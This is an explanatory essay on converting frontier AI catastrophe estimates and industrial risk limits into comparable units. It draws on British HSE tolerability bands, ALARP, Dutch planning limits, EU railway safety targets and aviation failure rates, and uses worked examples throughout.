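# Stating frontier AI risk limits in units that policymakers and the public can compare

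## The units in which a risk of death is stated

A risk limit is the highest risk of harm, expressed as a number, that a regulator or company will tolerate from a hazardous activity. Regulators of chemical plants, railways, offshore platforms and aircraft have used such limits for decades, usually expressing them in deaths or in failures that would cause deaths. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, has no equivalent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts a British government definition under which a frontier system can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. For AI, there are instead catastrophe estimates, which are stated probabilities that AI will cause mass death, extinction or comparable harm within a given period. Comparing one of these estimates with an industrial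 limit requires expressing both in the same units.

Risk figures can't be ranked against each other until they match in period, exposure (who faces the hazard, and for how long) and harm. "10% this decade" gives the chance of an event over ten years, but not how many people it would kill. "One in a million per year" normally refers to one person's chance of dying. An aviation rule of "fewer than one failure in a billion flight hours" limits how often a type of fault may occur, counting only time in flight.

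### An invented plant

*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* lists about 25 measures of risk, some of them for economic damage. A made-up chemical plant shows how the common ones relate. Suppose the plant can have only three accidents: one that kills 1 person, with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year; one that kills 10 people, at 1 in 10,000 a year; and one that kills 100 people, at 1 in 100,000 a year.

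Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills one specified or hypothetical person, usually per year. In *How to measure Risk?*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Haugen and Rausand calculate it for a location by multiplying each accident's frequency by the chance that the accident would kill a person there, then adding the products. For example, suppose the one-death accident never reaches a house outside the plant's fence, the ten-death accident would kill a person there with a probability of 2%, and the hundred-death accident would do so with a probability of 30%. The individual risk at the house is then 0.02 × 1/10,000 plus 0.3 × 1/100,000, or 5 in a million per year. This version assumes an unprotected person who never leaves the location, according to NTNU's *Risk Metrics*. A resident who spends half the year elsewhere has about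 half the risk.

Individual risk does not change when more people live near a hazard. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a guide for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, illustrates this with two sites that impose the same risk on each neighbour, although one has far more neighbours and so can kill far more people. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes practitioners who mistakenly reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is tolerable for one person, the tolerable risk to ten people must be 1 in a million. The limit for each person stays the same however many others are exposed.

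Societal risk relates how often accidents happen to how many people each one kills. Regulators commonly want to know both this and individual risk. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, individual risk bears on fairness, meaning how harm is distributed across a population, while societal risk bears on the total effect.

The simplest way to account for the number of people killed is to multiply each accident's frequency by its deaths and add the results. This gives expected deaths per year, which engineers also call potential loss of life. Each accident at the invented plant contributes 0.001, so the total is 0.003 a year, or one death every 333 years on average. If 300 people shared that risk equally, each would have an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year.

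A plant's expected deaths per year do not distinguish a small accident from a larger, less likely one. The figure is 0.003 for a plant whose only possible accident would kill 1 person and has a 3 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. It is also 0.003 if the accident would kill 100 people and has a 3 in 100,000 chance. Lewis considers the measure well suited to comparing designs for the same facility, but knows of no organisation that sets an explicit limit on it. Some engineers, including Stanley and colleagues, call this number "societal risk", which makes the difference between the two plants less clear.

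An F-N curve keeps the difference visible. It is a graph of the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people, with both axes on logarithmic scales, so that each step along an axis is a factor of ten. To build one, start with the deadliest accident and add frequencies on the way down:

| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident, per year | Frequency of N or more deaths (F), per year | Expected deaths per year |
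|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.11 in 1,000 | 0.001 |

The figure for 10 deaths is 1.1 in 10,000 because an accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills 10 or more. Lewis warns that this cumulative form is hard to read, especially for non-specialists. It is still useful because the area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* notes with a similar two-accident example. Here F is 1.11 in 1,000 at one death, 1.1 in 10,000 for each of the nine values from 2 to 10, and 1 in 100,000 for each of the ninety values from 11 to 100. These again add up to 0.003 deaths per year.

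A regulator can restrict societal risk by drawing a limit line on the same graph and treating any curve that crosses above it as intolerable. The invented plant's three points fall almost on a straight line with a slope of −1, so ten times the deaths corresponds to about a tenth of the frequency.

### Hours, flights and years

Workers face the hazards of a job only while they work, so many industries state the risk of death per hour worked. The fatal accident rate is the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is the total for 1,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year for 50 years. Members of the oil and gas producers' association IOGP reported 32 deaths in 4,159 million working hours in 2024, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). That is a rate of 0.77, or an individual risk of about 1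 in 65,000 a year for somebody who works 2,000 hours. In 2025 there were 52 deaths in 7% fewer hours, so the rate rose by 75%, according to Frost's *Monthly Reflections June 2026* (2026). Of the 52, 35 died in accidents with a single death and 17 died in five accidents that each killed more than one person. The rate would have been the same if all 52 had died in one explosion.

Aviation regulators state risk per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on aircraft systems, uses an "average probability per flight hour" for each failure condition, meaning each way in which the systems can fail. The well-known limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all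 systems together, by assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and giving each a hundredth of the total.

Accident statistics are also reported per flight or per departure. Multiplying an hourly rate by the length of a flight gives the risk for that flight, so at 1 in 10 million per hour, a two-hour flight carries a risk of 1 in 5 million. Multiplying the hourly rate by the number of hours a person flies in a year gives that person's annual risk.

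For a probability over several years the conversion needs a little algebra. Let P be the chance that an event happens within T years, and let r be the chance that it happens in any one year, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through all T years without the event is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times, and this must equal 1 − P. Solving for r gives

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A probability P of 10% over T = 10 years is equivalent to an annual probability r of 1.05%. Dividing P by T gives nearly the same answer when P is small, but the difference increases with P. For example, a 50% probability over ten years is equivalent to 6.7% a year, while division gives 5%.

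The formula assumes that the risk is constant, which suits a plant that runs in much the same way year after year. It suits AI less well because the systems change from one year to the next. A forecaster who says "10% this decade" might believe that the risk is zero for eight years and about 5.1% in each of the last two, in which case the formula's annual figure of 1.05% would be wrong for all ten years.

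The period can also be missing. In a 2023 survey, researchers asked AI specialists for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question gives no end date, so there is no T to put into the formula. Forecasts that run to 2100, like some of those collected in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), can be converted. A 10% probability by 2100 works out at about 0.14% a year, about a seventh of the annual rate for a 10% probability within a decade.

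Then there is the harm. "Doom" in the popular expression p(doom) can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and people can live through the last two. To get an individual risk, one has to multiply the yearly rate by the share of the population that the event would kill. With all of these assumptions written out, the opening examples fit into one column:

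| Statement | Added assumptions | One person's chance of dying, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% this decade | Constant risk; the event kills everyone | about 1 in 95 |
| 10% this decade | Constant risk; the event kills one person in ten | about 1 in 950 |
| One in a million per year | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One failure in a billion flight hours | 100 hours flown a year; the failure kills all on board | 1 in 10,000,000 |
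| The same limit for each of 100 failure conditions | As above | 1 in 100,000 |

### Credence and frequency

Converting these numbers to the same unit doesn't make them the same kind of number. A frequency comes from counting, such as the number of deaths in a given number of hours. A credence is a probability that expresses a person's degree of belief, and it is best read as a statement about the assessor's beliefs given the available knowledge, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). People who state credences often explain them with coins or dice. For example, someone with a credence of 10% in a catastrophe considers it about as likely as rolling a particular number on a ten-sided die. New information can change a credence overnight, and two people can hold very different credences about the same event without either having made a counting error. Researchers'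 answers to the 2023 survey question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Some industrial figures are estimates rather than counts. Haugen and Rausand distinguish safety performance indicators, which engineers calculate from what has happened at an installation, from risk indicators, which they estimate with models and general data and which present "our knowledge and belief" about a future activity. The IOGP's 0.77 is a safety performance indicator. The invented plant's 1 in 100,000 is a risk indicator, since nobody has observed such a plant for 100,000 years. An engineer would estimate it by combining failure rates for valves, tanks and alarms, many of them based on counted failures. There is no comparable set of component failure rates for AI catastrophe, and no standard method for estimating its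 probability.

### Total and marginal risk

AI catastrophe estimates and industrial limits also cover different sources of risk. An AI estimate usually covers everything that all developers will do, while an industrial limit covers one site or, in aviation, one failure condition. Companies with many sites face a similar mismatch. Lewis works through the case of a firm that decides how often it could survive a large accident anywhere in its business and then divides that allowance among 30 facilities. There is no agreed way to divide a worldwide AI risk among companies or models.

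AI developers mostly avoid the question of total risk by looking at marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to a baseline. Total risk includes the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little evidence for quantifying total risk. However, marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which may be human performance, the world as it was in, say, 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

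Suppose the chance of a man-made epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year, and each new model raises it by 5% over the level left by the previous one. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the total has risen by 63%, to about 1.6 in 1,000. Williams and colleagues worry about this kind of slow accumulation. A limit on total risk would catch it, but a limit on each model's marginal risk would do so only if the baseline stayed fixed.

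### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI companies and governments set thresholds in three kinds of units. A compute threshold refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order that is no longer in force had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Compute is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

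A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. When a model reaches it, the developer must add safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks of this type, and by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A capability threshold can mention deaths without stating a limit on the risk of death. OpenAI defined severe harm in its framework as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but attached no probability to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company a lower score for this omission.

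A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, like a limit line or an individual risk limit. It may refer to total risk or to marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a marginal threshold, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds the right standard in principle, but risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases by themselves.

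They propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company or regulator first fixes a tolerable risk, then maps the steps by which a capability could lead to deaths, and then sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies that skip this work lose the link between their safety measures and any concrete accident, which makes the measures harder to justify and calibrate. Such companies may also tolerate far more risk from one capability than from another, say from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, without having chosen to.

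## Numerical limits at chemical plants and other fixed sites

Britain began to publish numbers for tolerable risk after a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, concluded in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after Michael Barnes's inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point.

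Many experts disliked the idea. Some thought risk estimates were too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand. Others thought the public wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that an open discussion would only provoke objections. HSE thought that people who have to bear a risk are entitled to the best technical advice about it. It left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks.

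The word "tolerable" was new in this setting. In HSE's usage, tolerating a risk means living with it in return for a benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to workplace hazards in general. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a separate regulator since 2014, still uses the scheme for nuclear sites, according to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

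### Three bands of individual risk

HSE sorts risks into three bands:

| Band | One person's risk of death, per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (public) | The activity changes or stops, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator reduces the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
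| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, so long as precautions continue |

HSE based these numbers on risks that people in Britain were already running. For workers, it looked at the most dangerous occupations and found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk that any large group ordinarily accepted, in jobs such as roofing, offshore oil and coal-face mining. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced higher risks.

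HSE judged that the limit had to be at least ten times lower for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average person's yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. By 1999 that chance had fallen to 1 in 16,800, but HSE kept the limit.

The lower boundary, 1 in a million a year, was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE argued that a risk of this size doesn't worry people or change their ordinary behaviour, provided that they get some benefit and that proper precautions are in place. In 2001 it also compared the boundary with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises that risk by one part in 10,000.

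Barnes wanted tighter risk limits for Hinkley Point. He proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk to any member of the public, and HSE adopted it as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could achieve it. HSE kept the limit for other large plants at 1 in 10,000. Barnes also suggested an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers. HSE declined to make this a limit because the average depends on whether one counts contractors, temporary staff and employees who never go near the radiation.

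Limits derived this way reflect the risks people put up with, which may differ from the risks they would agree to if asked. HSE consulted on a draft of its 2001 document and received over 150 responses, many of them joint replies from interested parties. Most were favourable, which is some evidence of agreement, though mainly from organisations with a stake in the rules.

The limits usually apply to a hypothetical person, such as someone who works exactly forty hours a week or a child who never leaves the house nearest to a reactor. HSE explains that if the limits applied only to actual people, an employer could meet them without reducing the hazard, by periodically dismissing workers and hiring others so that nobody was exposed for long.

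Few workplaces come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying (including offshore oil and gas) and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These are averages over whole industries, and some jobs within each are more dangerous. Even so, HSE concedes that its limits, which it derived for the activities that are hardest to control, "rarely bite". Most of the pressure on operators comes from the duty to keep reducing risks within the tolerable band.

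### Rights, costs and the best available technique

HSE describes three "pure" criteria that regulators use, alone or in combination, to decide how much safety to demand. An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice means setting a maximum risk that anyone may be exposed to, whatever the benefits. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of preventing the harm. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances.

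Each criterion has a known fault. Regulators who rely on equity alone tend to assess unrealistic worst cases, and can alarm the public or impose costs out of proportion to the benefit. Utility alone sets no upper limit, so a profitable enough activity could impose any level of risk. It also leaves out moral objections. The technology criterion ignores cost. HSE gives the example of a furniture workshop having to install the clean-room equipment of a medicines factory.

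The three bands combine equity, utility and good technique. Equity governs the top band, where no benefit justifies the risk. Utility is the main criterion in the middle and lower bands, and good technique is a minimum requirement in all three. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is therefore only one part of the scheme, and an operator well below it may still have to spend money on safety.

### As low as reasonably practicable

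That obligation is older than the bands. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), an English court held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Engineers call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

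ONR says that, apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, the bands are a regulator's policy for deciding where to direct its attention, and no law requires an operator to get a risk into the tolerable or broadly acceptable band. The ALARP duty is law and applies in all three bands, so an operator can't defend itself merely by showing that its risk is below a numerical limit.

Operators usually begin with good practice, meaning precautions that the regulator already recognises as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. They then have to explain what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they have not done it. HSE sets out these two questions in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its instructions for inspectors of major chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. Engineering judgement is often enough to answer the second question,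 but for large investments, or where no good practice exists, the operator may have to compare costs and benefits in money.

The comparison requires a value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, taken from the appraisal of road schemes. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. It is a value for small reductions in risk, not a price on anyone's life. Economists infer these sums from what people already pay to avoid risks, or ask people directly. The results vary widely. The transport department proposed £500,000 (in 1987 prices), the very bottom of the range, because it did not want to move too far from the value already in use.

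HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. By 2008 the ordinary figure was about £1.65 million. According to a letter in the transport press by Francis (2018), *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, the transport department was using £2 million a decade later for preventing a fatal accident, which can involve more than one death.

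An operator must be willing to spend more on a safety measure than its benefit is worth, up to the point of gross disproportion. Courts have never put a number on that point, and HSE wrote in 1992 that neither the regulator nor the industry wanted one. In practice, regulators use rules of thumb. ONR starts from the factor of 10 for high risks suggested in evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE's guidance for chemical sites raises the factor with the risk, from at least 1 in the tolerable band to a suggested maximum of 10, but doesn't specify how fast it should rise. Above the individual limit, the operator must act almost regardless of cost. The operator's ability to pay is irrelevant at any level of risk, since otherwise a poorer company could run a more dangerous plant than its competitors.

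The worst accident at the invented plant in the previous section would kill 100 people and has an estimated frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. A safety system that made this accident impossible would prevent 0.001 expected deaths a year, or 0.03 over thirty years. At £2 million per death prevented, and without discounting future benefits, that is worth £60,000. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to install the system if it cost less than £600,000. A real calculation would include other savings, such as avoided clean-up costs, but the sum would still be small for ruling out a disaster because the engineers estimate that the accident is so rare. If the frequency were really 1 in 1,000 a year, the same calculation would justify spending up to £60 million.

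### Hazards without a usable estimate

Under HSE's procedure, assessors rely less on calculation and more on past experience of similar hazards as the likelihood of an accident becomes more uncertain. At the extreme, they assume that the accident will happen and consider only its consequences.

In rare cases, HSE would ban an activity outright because it can find no control measure that it would trust to work in practice. It gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes easily into the air, which Britain prohibited in 1967.

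ONR does not apply the numerical scheme to nuclear security. A saboteur or thief is an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and ONR considers numerical risk estimates less suited to such behaviour than to many safety problems. It assesses security qualitatively, based on the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and the harm an attack could do.

Even estimates of accident risk depend partly on judgement. In 1988 HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at around 1 in a million a year. It then allowed for factors that it could not quantify at the time, and concluded that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

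### Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years

For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE sets its societal criterion at a single combination of deaths and frequency. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident there killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The point comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to homes. HSE studied what a major accident there could do to residents, and the installations became safer as a result. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion thus generalises a political decision about one place, where the plants and houses already existed and removing either would have been expensive.

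The number of deaths paired with a frequency of about 1 in 5,000 a year has changed. In 1991 an official committee on the transport of dangerous substances needed a benchmark and read the Canvey results as 500 deaths at that frequency. In its 1992 revision, HSE described the improved Canvey risk as an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at that frequency, but "casualties" can include the injured. The 2001 document uses 50 deaths, and HSE does not explain the reduction where it sets the limit. On a limit line with a slope of −1, moving the point from 500 deaths to 50 makes the entire line ten times stricter.

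HSE's guidance for chemical sites, which Stanley and colleagues date to 2012, draws just such a line through the 50-death point. Its formula is

F = 0.01 / N

where F is the highest tolerable frequency for N or more deaths. A second line, a hundred times lower, marks the top of the broadly acceptable band. The guidance also converts the upper line into expected deaths, at 0.075 a year for a whole site, which is the area under the line between 1 death and 1,000. The invented plant's 0.003 a year is well below this.

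HSE has been much more lenient above the line than the word "intolerable" suggests. Its guidance, since withdrawn, called risk there uncomfortably high. It described a policy of not enforcing reductions where the problem was purely societal, meaning no single person's risk was too high. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and might achieve larger ones when they replaced old equipment.

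This leniency affected about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites, which exceeded the 50-death criterion, according to *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (2009) by O'Donnell, an HSE official. O'Donnell adds that Britain had well-established limits for individual risk but no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. Risk estimates also depend on who makes them and why. A site operator looking for improvements tries to use its own data and may aim for a best estimate, while a regulator advising on nearby building makes more cautious assumptions, including that the site holds as much of each substance as its permit allows.

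HSE is stricter about proposed houses, because refusing permission costs little compared with altering an existing plant. It advises against most housing where a resident's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas would be above 10 in a million. A dangerous dose is one that could kill vulnerable people and would injure or severely distress most others. HSE raises no objection below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers the size of the development and how vulnerable its residents would be.

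HSE judges these proposals one at a time. By 1992 it had assessed more than 5,000 in detail, and it remarked that each would add very little to the national risk, although together they would add a good deal. Williams and colleagues worry about the same accumulation with AI models. The transport committee tried to construct a national benchmark by multiplying Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous cargo by the tonnage handled nationwide, but it could not decide whether a risk above that benchmark was intolerable.

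The same difficulty arose with reactors. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had dropped the programme limit because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry, and decisions on new stations would come one at a time, possibly from competing companies. HSE instead limited the risk of a major accident at any one plant.

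### The Dutch limits

The Netherlands set stricter limits and applied them through planning law. A 2004 decree on hazardous establishments limits the risk at homes to 1 in a million a year, calculated for an unprotected person who never leaves the spot. That is one hundredth of the British limit for the public and equal to the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements.

For societal risk the Dutch used a guide value, which applied to accidents with ten or more deaths:

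F = 0.001 / N²

Local authorities could approve a plan that exceeded it, but had to justify the decision. Because N is squared, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. The gap between the two countries therefore widens with the size of the accident:

| Deaths (N or more) | British line, per year | Dutch guide value, per year | Invented plant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
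| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | none |

The invented plant's accident risk is about ten times below the British line but, for accidents with 100 deaths, a hundred times above the Dutch value. The individual risk at its nearest house is 5 in a million. Britain tolerates that if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, while the Dutch rule would not allow a house there. Because the same risk can be acceptable in one country and not in another, anyone who says that a hazard "meets industrial standards" has to name the country as well as the number.

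Squaring N expresses scale aversion, the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. The British line has no such weighting. O'Donnell reports that a literature review for HSE found little evidence that society is averse to multiple deaths as such, though the type of accident and whether a government or business was to blame did matter. A second study found some qualitative support for scale aversion in decisions as a whole, but concluded that the balance of opinion was against building it into the numerical estimate. On that evidence, public attitudes neither require nor rule out the Dutch exponent, so it is a policy choice.

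The Dutch Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, kept the limit of 1 in a million for homes but changed the treatment of societal risk. Each hazardous site now has "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas, where people indoors could die without extra protection. A local authority that allows building there must take the danger to groups into account, for example by keeping out hospitals or requiring stronger construction. It no longer has to calculate an F-N curve and compare it with the guide value. Writers on risk still quote that guide value, the better-known half of the Dutch system, as a national standard, but it has lost its formal role.

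### Errors in applying the limits

Engineers make mistakes with these numbers even at the sites regulators designed them for. Stanley and colleagues collected examples of these mistakes from layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding how reliable a plant's safety systems need to be. An analyst estimates how often one accident, such as an overfilled tank, would happen with the existing safeguards, then compares the estimate with a target frequency. If the estimate is above the target, the plant needs another safeguard. A target that is too lenient leaves people unprotected, while one that is too strict makes the company buy and maintain equipment it doesn't need.

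A common error is to calculate one type of risk and judge it by the limit for the other. Suppose an explosion that would kill ten people has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year, which seems to just reach the individual limit for workers of 1 in 1,000 a year. But if 50 workers share the danger equally, each has a risk of only 1 in 50,000 a year, so the comparison overstates the individual risk by a factor of fifty.

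Conversely, individual risk can understate the danger to a group. A supermarket near a chemical works exposes each shopper to a tiny risk because nobody stays long, but the shop may be full when an accident happens. HSE's planning advice accounts for this by treating a shop with 100 people at peak times as equivalent to ten houses.

Individual risk depends on how many people share the danger, so a group with fewer deaths can face a higher risk per person. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians. The site has 30 operators, who take turns on shift, but only eight technicians. If the accident happened, an operator would have a 6 in 30 chance of dying and a technician a 4 in 8 chance, two and a half times as high.

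Another error is to apply a limit for a whole site, such as the 50-death criterion, to each type of accident separately. A site might have ten possible types of accident, each of which would kill 50 people and have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Each type alone would be at half the limit, but their combined frequency would be 1 in 1,000 a year, which is five times the limit.

To avoid this, companies commonly divide the site's limit by ten before applying it to one accident, assuming that a site has about ten possible accidents of similar importance. Stanley and colleagues admit that this rule is rough but consider it good enough, given how inaccurate the estimates are. They also recommend aiming below the maximum. For an accident with one death at an existing site, they start in the middle of the tolerable band, at 1 in 1,000 a year, and divide by ten. The resulting target of 1 in 10,000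 a year is a hundredth of the limit for the whole site. For a new site, they propose 1 in 100,000.

Individual limits need the same adjustment, because a worker's yearly risk is the sum of the risks from every hazard the worker faces. Companies have no common method for setting or adjusting these limits. Stanley and colleagues found that similar plants had targets that sometimes differed by orders of magnitude, with little justification. They also found assessments in which several errors had cancelled out, so the plant had roughly the right protection by luck.

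## Numerical limits on railways and offshore platforms

Regulators of railways and offshore platforms use a person's yearly risk of death for some purposes, but they also set limits per train-kilometre, per operating hour, and on how often a protected room on a platform may fail. Whereas a chemical plant's neighbours live at a known distance from it, trains carry their hazard across a country, and offshore crews work and sleep on top of theirs.

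### Reference values for national railways

When European countries opened their railways to competing operators, EU legislators feared that inexperienced newcomers would make rail travel less safe, and that countries with very different safety levels would each write their own rules and divide the market again. Their 2004 directive on railway safety called for common safety targets, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) set out how to calculate them.

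The unit of harm is "fatalities and weighted serious injuries", in which one serious injury counts as a tenth of a death. An accident that kills one person and seriously injures five therefore scores 1.5. Statisticians add up a year's scores and divide by train-kilometres, the total distance travelled by all trains that year. They do this separately for passengers, employees, level-crossing users, trespassers and others, and then for everybody together.

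Each country has a national reference value for each class of person, meaning the highest level of risk that is tolerable there. The value comes from the country's own accident record, so a country with a poor record has a lenient limit. These are some of the values in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012), in weighted deaths per billion train-kilometres:

| Class of person | UK | Germany | Romania | Common target |
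|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers (passenger trains only) | 2.73 | 8.13 | 170 | 170 |
| Employees | 5.17 | 12.6 | 21.2 | 77.9 |
| Level-crossing users | 23.5 | 67.8 | 341 | 710 |
| Trespassers | 84.5 | 113 | 829 | 2,050 |
| Others | 7.0 | 3.05 | 4.51 | 14.5 |
| Everybody | 120 | 203 | 1,240 | 2,590 |

Each common safety target for European railways is the worst national value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. No country was ten times worse than the average, so every target equals the worst country's value. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022) found that this gave countries with poor records no incentive to catch up. The multiplier would have had to fall to about five to affect any country.

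The bottom row, which the Commission calls "risk to society as a whole", is a rate of total harm, like expected deaths per year. It is not societal risk in the sense of an F-N curve. Trespassers make up about 70% of the British figure.

The averaging method also gives little weight to unusual years, including those with disasters, because each year's weight is the inverse of its distance from the plain average. Suppose a country scores 2 in each of five years and 14 in a sixth because of one terrible crash. The plain average is 4, but the weighted average is about 2.5.

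The agency compares a country's latest year and its five-year weighted average with the reference value. The country passes if either is no higher than the reference value, or if the average is within 20% of it. If the country fails, the agency removes its worst recent accident from the statistics, provided that accident was worse than any in the data behind the reference value. Removing it makes some sense for detecting a trend, since one crash is weak evidence of whether a railway is deteriorating. But it also means that the targets mostly measure everyday accidents and barely limit rare catastrophes.

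A country that still fails may be found to have a "possible" or "probable" deterioration in safety, depending partly on whether accidents have become more frequent than chance would explain. It must then explain the causes to the Commission and, if the deterioration is probable, submit a safety plan "if appropriate". It faces no further penalty. The European Union Agency for Railways counted 74 such findings between 2010 and 2020. It could find 17 of the 31 explanatory reports that were due from 2014 to 2019.

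The reference values rest on data from 2004 to 2009, when railways were more dangerous. As an experiment, the agency recalculated them with data from 2013 to 2017 and repeated an early step of its 2020 assessment. The old values produced 11 failures, none of them for passengers, while the newer ones produced 31, with seven countries failing on each of the two passenger measures. Only three failures appeared in both sets. Later steps might have cleared some of these countries, but the results suggest that limits can miss a decline in safety if nobody updates them.

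The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) still used the 2012 national reference values (NRVs), and the notice for the 2026 report lists "outdated NRVs" as a known weakness. But in most member states, these values are the only quantitative safety targets the railways have.

### One failure in a billion operating hours

Railway engineers need a different kind of limit when they design a signalling computer or a door control, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) provides two. If a function's failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the designer need not reduce the risk further once the failure is "highly improbable", meaning at most one in a billion per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and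 kill at least one, the target is one in 10 million per operating hour. "Directly" means without any further failure, so a designer can use a less demanding target where another barrier would stop the accident.

These targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems but not to purely mechanical ones, and only where no code of practice or comparable existing system already covers the hazard. The manufacturer must also follow recognised quality processes to control systematic faults, such as a software error that recurs whenever the same conditions arise. The estimate must be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the requirements.

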